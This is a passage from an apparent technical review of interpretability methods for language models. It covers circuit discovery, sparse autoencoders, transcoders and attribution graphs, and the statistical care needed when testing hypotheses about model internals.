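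One possible explanation for one-way transfer, the most common result, is that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two, but the circuit for two people scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. This would make sense if handling three people requires everything needed for two, plus something extra. If most one-way transfers have this explanation, researchers could cover a task by analysing its hardest variant.

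Some one-way transfers look more like failures of the circuit search. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on active sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on the passive sentences scored only 0.52. The passive circuit can therefore hardly be the best description of how the model handles passives. The pair still counts as a one-way transfer because the passive circuit did worse than the active circuit on the active sentences.

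Even where circuits really differ, the differences may be gradual. In Qwen's entity binding circuits, edge overlap fell steadily as the queried objects moved further apart in the list, from at least 60% for neighbours to 41% for the first and eighth, and transfer weakened similarly. A list of the model's circuits would need a rule for where one circuit ends and the next begins, and neither the task's name nor the object's position provides an obvious one.

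### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, data-driven circuit discovery, is to sort the prompts into groups first and find a circuit for each group. In their version:

1. Score every edge on each prompt with EAP-IG, but don't average the scores.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges these are.
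3. Use PCA to summarise each record in 20 numbers.
4. Group similar prompts with K-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

Without using task labels, the method split mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect object and copying prompts into seven groups. Circuits from the copying groups worked on copying prompts and scored near zero on almost all the others, and the reverse held for the indirect object groups. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, each circuit worked on both tasks.

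Separating variants of a single task was harder. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups matched the variants well, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants for only four pairs, and more weakly for a fifth. Random groups showed some separation for two of these seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

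The researchers also had to specify how many variants to look for within a task, because the automatic rule produced too many groups, and that number isn't known for a new dataset. The groups depend on the accuracy of the edge scores and could reflect differences in wording that don't affect how the model reaches its answer. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common and decide which group a new prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking where each circuit works.

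### Consistency and specificity

We can also learn little about a task from a circuit because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose checking whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others.

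They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a difficult set of science questions. For each task, they took 1,000 examples and listed the 10% of units that scored highest on each example. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared on at least half of these lists.

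Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 80 points and ablating the others lowered it by an average of 75, for instance, the gap would be 5 points. The researchers calculated both measures for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. They used EAP-IG and a second attribution method, relevance patching, which changes how the gradients pass back through the model:

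| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

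In the Gemma models, the number of MLP blocks explains much of the result for large components. Gemma-2-2B has 234 large components, so a list of the top 10% has 23 or 24 places. EAP-IG ranks the model's 26 MLP blocks so highly that they fill almost the entire list. Any two such lists are bound to be similar, and removing nearly every MLP block would hurt performance on almost any task. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.2-3B most of the places go to attention heads and the specificity gap under EAP-IG was still about zero.

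Li and Subramani also tested the components that remained after they excluded those shared by two tasks. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the leftover components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether a component appears in an EAP-IG circuit may therefore depend more on EAP-IG than on the task.

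This result can be reconciled with the finding that the addition circuit is useless for entity binding, because the two studies intervened on the model differently. Li and Subramani removed whole components, while Rai and colleagues kept only chosen connections between components. A model can need the same MLP block for two tasks but pass different information through it for each. Removing the block then harms performance on both tasks, but keeping only the connections used for one is not enough for the other.

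### Whether finer units solve the problem

Neurons are more specific, but their low reuse means that a fixed list of neurons covers very little of what matters on any one example. SAE latents are supposed to correspond to recognisable features, but their reuse was also low in a preliminary test by Li and Subramani, who used public SAEs of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the improvement coming from addition. Large components had at least 91% reuse on every task. The average specificity gap, as a share of each task's normal accuracy, was 28.3% for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Latent circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits. Using SAEs with four times as many latents did not increase reuse on the three tasks tested.

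When the researchers ablated the 256 latents that recurred across prompts in the indirect object task, the model still answered every prompt correctly. When they instead ablated the highest-scoring latents for each prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

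Low reuse therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a common mechanism. The supervised dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built for this task has a separate direction for each name. Each name appears in only a small share of the prompts, so even if the dictionary were perfect, its direction could not belong to a circuit limited to units that recur in half of them. An account of the task would have to group these directions into a variable, such as "the indirect object", and explain how the model uses whichever value is present, which a list of recurring units cannot do.

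### Different circuits for the same computation

Two different circuits don't prove that there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common its tokens were in the models' training text. The task was to copy a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The researchers tested four bands of token frequency and a fifth condition that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. They ran the ACDC method three times for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

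The models seem to use largely the same mechanism for every band, even though the circuits found for each band contain different edges and those for rare tokens are larger. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between runs with common and rare tokens, and found that the representations were interchangeable. They call the misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

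Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits that worked equally well. Méloux and colleagues had found many circuits that gave exactly the right answers in tiny XOR networks, and this result extends their finding to language models. Makou and colleagues suggest that when a model has several redundant routes, small changes in the input can affect which edges a search method keeps.

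To check that the search and transfer tests could detect a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and the other for answering from memory. Direct ablations of six trained models confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave the same pattern as copying. The transfer test could miss an accuracy advantage for a band's own circuit if it was below 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and the researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

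These results fit well with those of Rai and colleagues, who found that copying circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons. They are also a reason to be careful with the milder failures for other tasks, where each circuit came from a single search. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, as Makou and colleagues recommend, would help separate real differences from chance variation in the search.

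The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid the differences between circuits, because the extra connections accounted for much of their accuracy.

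An account of the whole model could count one mechanism many times. A catalogue of every distinct set of edges could have 75 entries for copying in these five models, when each model may need only one.

### Sorting units across twelve tasks

If some parts serve many tasks and others only a few, researchers could try to describe the shared parts once and then add the rest. *Beyond Patching* does this for twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each prompt. It needs no changed prompts to find the important units. It calculates how the loss on each prompt would change with the weights, averages the results over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, and finds a few directions that the prompts have in common.

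The method then checks whether two tasks use similar directions within the same unit. The units are the model's 144 attention heads and the two weight matrices in each of its 12 MLP blocks. This check is stricter than asking whether both tasks need the unit, since two tasks could use the same head in unrelated ways. The method labels a unit "universal", specific to a family of related tasks, specific to one task, or mixed.

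To test these labels, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a set of units and measured the change in the logit difference:

| Set of units | Number of units | Change on the tasks it should serve | Change on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 to 4.51 | None: it should serve all twelve |
| Comparing numbers | 2 | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.50 to −0.02 |
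| Subject–verb agreement | 2 | 0.53 to 0.80 | −0.01 to 2.20 |
| Facts about countries | 1 | 0.59 to 0.82 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Indirect object identification | 6 | 0.67 | −0.53 to −0.04 |

The universal units are all attention heads in the first three layers, and the specialised units are mostly heads in later layers. The method also independently identified six heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand, and assigned them specifically to the indirect object task.

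Some labels are less convincing. The two units for subject–verb agreement raised the score on a gender bias test by 2.20, far more than on any of the agreement tasks. The indirect object units lowered the score on a task about the colours of objects by 0.53, although Li and Subramani cite earlier research that found the circuits for these two tasks share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium.

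The shared units also differ from those Li and Subramani found in Llama-3.2-3B, where 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The models, tasks and scoring methods all differ. *Beyond Patching* divides a unit's score by its number of parameters, so that large MLP matrices don't rank highly just because of their size.

The labels also depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers grouped the tasks into families before sorting the units, and a unit can be specific only relative to the other tasks tested. A head that serves only one of twelve short language tasks could turn out to have a much broader use, like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study that seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Researchers would have to revise such an account as they add tasks.

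### What a task circuit can claim

One defence of task-based work is that a circuit is meant to explain the model's behaviour only on the prompts in its dataset. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found is not wrong just because GPT-2 small handles "Person X" and "Person Y" differently. On this view, a circuit's failure to transfer to other prompts shows the limits of the explanation. This is a fair reply to most of the results on variants, provided that researchers don't describe the circuit as the model's mechanism for a broad ability. It is less helpful for mixed circuits, which can combine several mechanisms and still be highly faithful on the prompts used to find them.

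It may also be wrong to expect circuits to be specific to one task. Li and Subramani suggest that training may encourage models to develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and to reuse them for many purposes. If so, an account of the whole model would describe these operations and how different tasks combine them, and the overlap between circuits would help explain how the model works.

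More varied prompts and finer units could address some of the remaining problems. Testing each circuit on controlled variants of the prompts can show where it stops working, and repeating the search can show whether that limit is stable. Finer units would also need an explanation of when the model uses each one, since neither neurons nor SAE latents gave circuits that were both consistent and specific.

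Even correct circuits for separate tasks may not work when combined. The experiments with mixed prompts show that a single circuit can serve two tasks, but the search had access to prompts from both. A more direct test would be to find the two circuits separately, keep both intact while ablating everything else, and check whether the model can still do each task. If it can't, the components added for one task interfere with the other, and even a complete set of task circuits would not explain the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues try to build weight components that can be combined without this interference.

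## Discovery without a task followed by controlled tests

Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a factorisation to find a variable that nobody had thought of, then writing minimal pairs to test whether the model uses it. The dictionary then doesn't have to be unique or complete, because it only supplies candidates to test.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. By then, SAEs had performed worse than simple baselines on large benchmarks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

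### Known and unknown concepts

Their argument has five steps:

1. The benchmarks on which SAEs do badly name the concept in advance. They ask whether a name belongs to a basketball player, for example, or whether someone can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge.
2. Other methods have a natural advantage when the concept is known. A classifier can read the original activation, which contains at least as much information as the SAE's reconstruction. Someone who wants a model to mention a bridge can ask for it in the prompt.
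3. Those methods are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has named yet.
4. An SAE produces such a list, short enough to search and specific enough to be informative.
5. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can check that concept directly and ignore the latent. An unreliable latent then does much less harm than it would in detection or steering.

"Unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. The concept itself can be familiar, as surprise is, even if not everyone knows whether it makes people click on a headline.

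Much of the evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025). Its method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as clicks. It trains a small SAE on text embeddings without using the outcome. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave exactly 20 of them. Finally, for each remaining latent, GPT-4o compares texts where it is more active with texts where it is less active, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

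To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each description. The researchers used these marks, without the latents, to predict the outcome from all 20 descriptions together, and counted the descriptions with a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05/20). They compared the results with those of three other methods. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to label its neurons, BERTopic groups texts by topic, and HypoGeniC uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

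| Method | Clicks on headlines | Restaurant ratings | Party of a speaker in Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Some of the findings were new. An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 short phrases that distinguish the parties. When Movva and colleagues generated a longer list of 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still helped predict the party after the researchers accounted for the phrases.

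A latent can predict the outcome while its description does not, so the method depends on good descriptions. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

where δ is 1 minus the lower of the description's precision and recall, divided by the share of texts without the property (the smaller share, if the latent and the description differ). Suppose that headlines that activate a latent win 60% of comparisons and other headlines win 40%, so S is 0.20. If the latent and its description each apply to 10% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The description must then have an S of at least 0.09. If precision and recall are 0.75, δ is 0.28 and the formula guarantees nothing.

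### Weak points in the argument

The same five researchers wrote the position paper and the study of hypothesis generation, so the argument relies heavily on their own results. The other main example is Anthropic's work on tracing computations, described below.

The second step also explains only part of SAEs' poor record. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, but an SAE could still make a concept easier to learn from a few labelled examples by giving the concept its own latent. The benchmark with 113 classification tasks included tests with scarce data and noisy labels, and SAEs didn't perform better there either. This is evidence that the dictionaries were not isolating those concepts well.

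Testing hypotheses can expose false ones, but it can't recover a concept that the dictionary missed. Hypotheses can also come from methods other than SAEs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that a method based on language model agents found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as its baselines.

A study can also start with a known category and discover the cues that identify it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to find cues that distinguish AI-written text, then builds strong classifiers from them.

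Most importantly for interpretability, success at generating hypotheses is little evidence of how a model computes anything. HypotheSAEs describes patterns in a collection of texts, and any dictionary that helps find them will do. The hypotheses are also not yet causal claims. In the headline data, a website randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks are effects of the headlines. But the two headlines could differ in several ways, so "mentions being surprised" might predict clicks because of something else that such headlines have in common. Testing whether the mention of surprise itself matters would require pairs of headlines that differ only in that mention.

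Researchers can add some control earlier, when they select latents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the regression to account for variables that the researcher names, such as the policy area of a speech. Suppose Republicans mention fairness more often than Democrats in debates on tax, and less often in debates on health. The two differences could cancel out across all speeches, and a search that ignored the policy area would then miss both.

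### Searching for behaviour that nobody specified

The same approach can help auditors find out what a model does without deciding in advance what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares responses from several chatbots. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context much more often than GPT-5. Others concern corrupted characters and particular punctuation marks, which few people would think to test for.

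Peng, Movva and colleagues describe an analysis of the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots. It found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Another analysis found that the larger of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

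These audits need only text, so outsiders can run them on models whose weights are private. But they can't identify which part of a model causes a behaviour, because that requires reading and changing the model's activations.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a dictionary learned without a task to describe a circuit for a chosen task. Their procedure for Pythia-70M is:

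1. Train SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer.
2. Write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, ε. The sum is exact, so the model's output doesn't change.
3. Write minimal pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
4. Estimate how much this preference would change if each latent, or each error ε, took its value from the other prompt. The estimate averages gradients over ten points.
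5. Keep the latents and errors with large effects, then select the connections between them in a similar way.

They tested this on four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's behaviour on new sentences, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is biased in favour of the SAEs, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. The SAE circuits did far worse without the error terms in the residual stream.

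One circuit was small enough to read in full. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundaries of the clause in the middle, and the circuit uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The sentence pairs differed only in the number of the subject, and nobody had to propose a boundary detector beforehand. But this 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the explanation is plausible but covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

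Marks and colleagues also used latents to correct a classifier. They trained it to identify people's professions using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person then read descriptions of the latents in its circuit, and the researchers ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the ablation raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the share of answers that matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining then raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

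This correction didn't require labelled examples in which gender doesn't predict profession. Someone still had to recognise which latents were irrelevant, which is easier for gender than for an unfamiliar property. Li and Subramani found that the important latents often changed from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't assume that a circuit of latents found on one set of prompts will apply to others.

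### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from a single prompt instead of a set of pairs. Working at Anthropic, they trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's approximation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

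ŷ_ℓ = c₁D₁→ℓ + c₂D₂→ℓ + … + c_ℓD_ℓ→ℓ

where c_j holds the coefficients of the latents at layer j, and D_j→ℓ contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. The researchers trained it on varied text, as for an SAE, without choosing a task.

To trace a prompt, the researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and add a correction for its errors, so that the output matches the original model exactly. They also keep each attention head's pattern of attention as it was on that prompt. The influence of one latent on another is then a simple product. As Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Insights*, a direct connection from latent s to latent t in a transcoder contributes

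c_s × (d_s · e_t)

where d_s is the direction that s writes and e_t is the direction that t reads. The part in brackets is the same for every input, and only c_s changes. If c_s is 2, d_s is (1, 0) and e_t is (0.5, 3), the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Information that passes through attention heads adds further terms.

An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the predicted token. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then manually group latents with similar roles.

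In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "36+59=". The graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On the last-digit path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated latents for that combination, which promoted answers ending in 5. On the size paths, latents for rough sizes promoted answers near 92. Together, the paths led to 95.

The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of chosen groups of latents in the original model:

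- Reversing the latents for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98.
- Reversing the latents for the approximate sizes of the two numbers suppressed the size path and left the last-digit path alone.
- Reversing the latents for the combination of 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

These results are good evidence that the paths are partly separate. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, but reversing the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect if the model had added 6 to itself. The researchers therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

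They also ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly when each latent was active. Some labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9". Ordinary text may not separate these two possibilities, but 7 + 8 does, because its sum also ends in 5.

### How much the graphs explain

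Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a separate test, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, without corrections for its errors, predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, they used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Matching the original model's output doesn't show that the transcoder computes it in the same way.

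When the same changes were made inside the original model and its corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single graph is therefore better evidence for a short step than for a long chain of steps.

Another limitation is that the method fixes the attention patterns and so doesn't explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the method.

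Even this approach sometimes needs minimal pairs. By default, a graph shows only active latents, but a latent can also matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names normally suppress latents for "can't answer". Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". They expect such pairs to be important in future work.

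### A complete procedure

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer emails into "urgent" and "routine", and a researcher wants to know whether anything unexpected affects the decision. A public dictionary with 16,384 latents is available for one of the model's layers. All results in this example are invented.

1. **Find candidates.** The researcher runs 2,000 emails through the model and measures how each latent's activity correlates with the margin, the logit difference between "urgent" and "routine". The researcher takes the 20 strongest correlations and tests them on another 2,000 emails, with a threshold of 0.05/20. Three latents pass.
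2. **Describe one.** A latent is active on emails that thank the reader in advance. This label is only a guess, since those emails may also be more polite or contain more requests.
3. **Write minimal pairs.** In 200 emails, the researcher changes "Thank you in advance for your help" to "Thank you again for your help". The latent's average value falls from 2.0 to 0.1, and the margin falls by 0.8. Removing "please" instead hardly affects the latent.
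4. **Intervene.** The researcher replaces the activation a with a + (c′ − c)d, where d is the latent's direction and c and c′ are its values on the original and changed emails. This leaves the rest of the activation as it was, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. The margin falls by 0.5, or 62.5% of the full effect. Changes of the same size along the directions of 100 other active latents lower it by 0.1 at most.
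5. **Repeat on fresh data.** The researcher fixes the layer, the latent and the measure, then writes new pairs from other customers' emails. The latent now accounts for 55% of the effect.
6. **Try other tasks.** The latent also affects which of two emails the model chooses to answer first, but not how it summarises them.

The researcher can now claim that, for emails like these, part of the effect of advance thanks on the model's priorities passes through this latent. If the pairs had changed the margin but the intervention had not, the phrase would still affect the margin, but through another route in the model.

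Once the researcher has named the variable, they may no longer need the latent. Averaging the difference in activations across the pairs gives a supervised direction, which might account for more of the effect than the latent does. The SAE would still have been useful, because its latent led the researcher to write the pairs.

### Why the data have to be fresh

If none of the 16,384 latents had any relation to urgency, testing each at the 5% level would still produce

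16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

apparent discoveries by chance. If ten latents really were related to urgency and all ten passed, only about 1.2% of the hits would be real. With 2,000 emails and roughly independent latents, the strongest chance correlation would typically be around 0.09. It would look more impressive than many real effects, but its expected value on new emails would be zero.

A stricter threshold can also limit false hits. Dividing 0.05 by the number of latents gives a p-value threshold of about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. But even a real effect tends to look too large in the data used to select it. Testing on fresh data corrects for this, and the threshold can be less strict because only 20 candidates remain. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise proposes that people who generate hypotheses on a large scale use tests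 designed for that scale.

The same problem can arise during an intervention. For each group of latents in their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect on the output. Choosing the range this way is reasonable when exploring, but it tends to overstate the effect. Choosing the range on some prompts and measuring the effect on others would avoid this.

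### Missing and misleading latents

The most serious objection is that nobody can follow up a feature the dictionary lacks. The occlusion that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small can cause such gaps, and testing the remaining latents later would not reveal them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost everything the graph showed on the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

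The error terms show where an explanation is incomplete, and other searches can cover some of the gaps. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs in which unknown concepts change. But finding no problem using two dictionaries is weak evidence that none exists.

A poor dictionary can also misdirect the controlled tests, because someone who trusts a wrong label will write pairs that vary the wrong property. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the token on which a latent is active may not be the one that activated it, and that automatic labels can be as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". They therefore trace which earlier tokens contributed through the attention heads and show only those to the labelling model.

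Well-chosen pairs should expose a wrong label, because the latent won't respond as predicted. Splitting is harder to deal with. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. A researcher who intervened on only one of the active latents might wrongly conclude that the model has no general way of producing the word. Intervening on the whole group helps, but the researcher has to decide which latents belong to it.

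### Whether a dictionary is worth its cost

Training can take more resources than any other part of the work. Marks and colleagues call it the main obstacle to applying their method to larger models, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders need significant resources up front. Suppose training a dictionary takes 1,000 hours of computing, and the dictionary saves five hours on each later question. The time saved matches the training time only after 200 questions.

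Sharing makes that number easier to reach. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that people can also use through the Neuronpedia website. Given a model with pre-trained transcoders, the library computes an attribution graph, displays it and lets the user test the graph by changing latents.

Small dictionaries for a single collection of texts are already cheap. These are the running times and language model fees that Movva and colleagues report for the speeches in Congress, at prices from January 2025:

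| Method | Time in minutes | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18.1 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, without checking the descriptions | 7.9 | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3.0 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 575.4 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 904.9 | $69.92 |

The time for HypotheSAEs includes training the SAE, which needs only about 1,000 latents. HypoGeniC and NLParam are slower than HypotheSAEs, even though they used 20,000 speeches and it used 114,000, because a language model has to process every training example to score their hypotheses.

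Training a dictionary for a single task can take even less compute. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the attention heads' outputs for ten prompts. Half the prompts required the behaviour, and the other half were altered to have no correct answer. Heads with latents that appeared only on the first kind became the candidate circuit. This usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, and in most comparisons it was better than slower methods at recovering known circuits. But the researcher has to choose the behaviour before training, so the dictionary can't be used to discover new ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' idea of decomposing a model's weights on only part of the data would involve a similar trade-off.

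Some questions may not need a trained dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues say that their method can produce useful insights with ordinary MLP neurons, although transcoders did better on their measures. If circuits are as compact as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims, the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for latents may not hold generally. A researcher who already suspects that saying "thanks in advance" affects how a model sorts emails can start by writing pairs of emails with and without the phrase.
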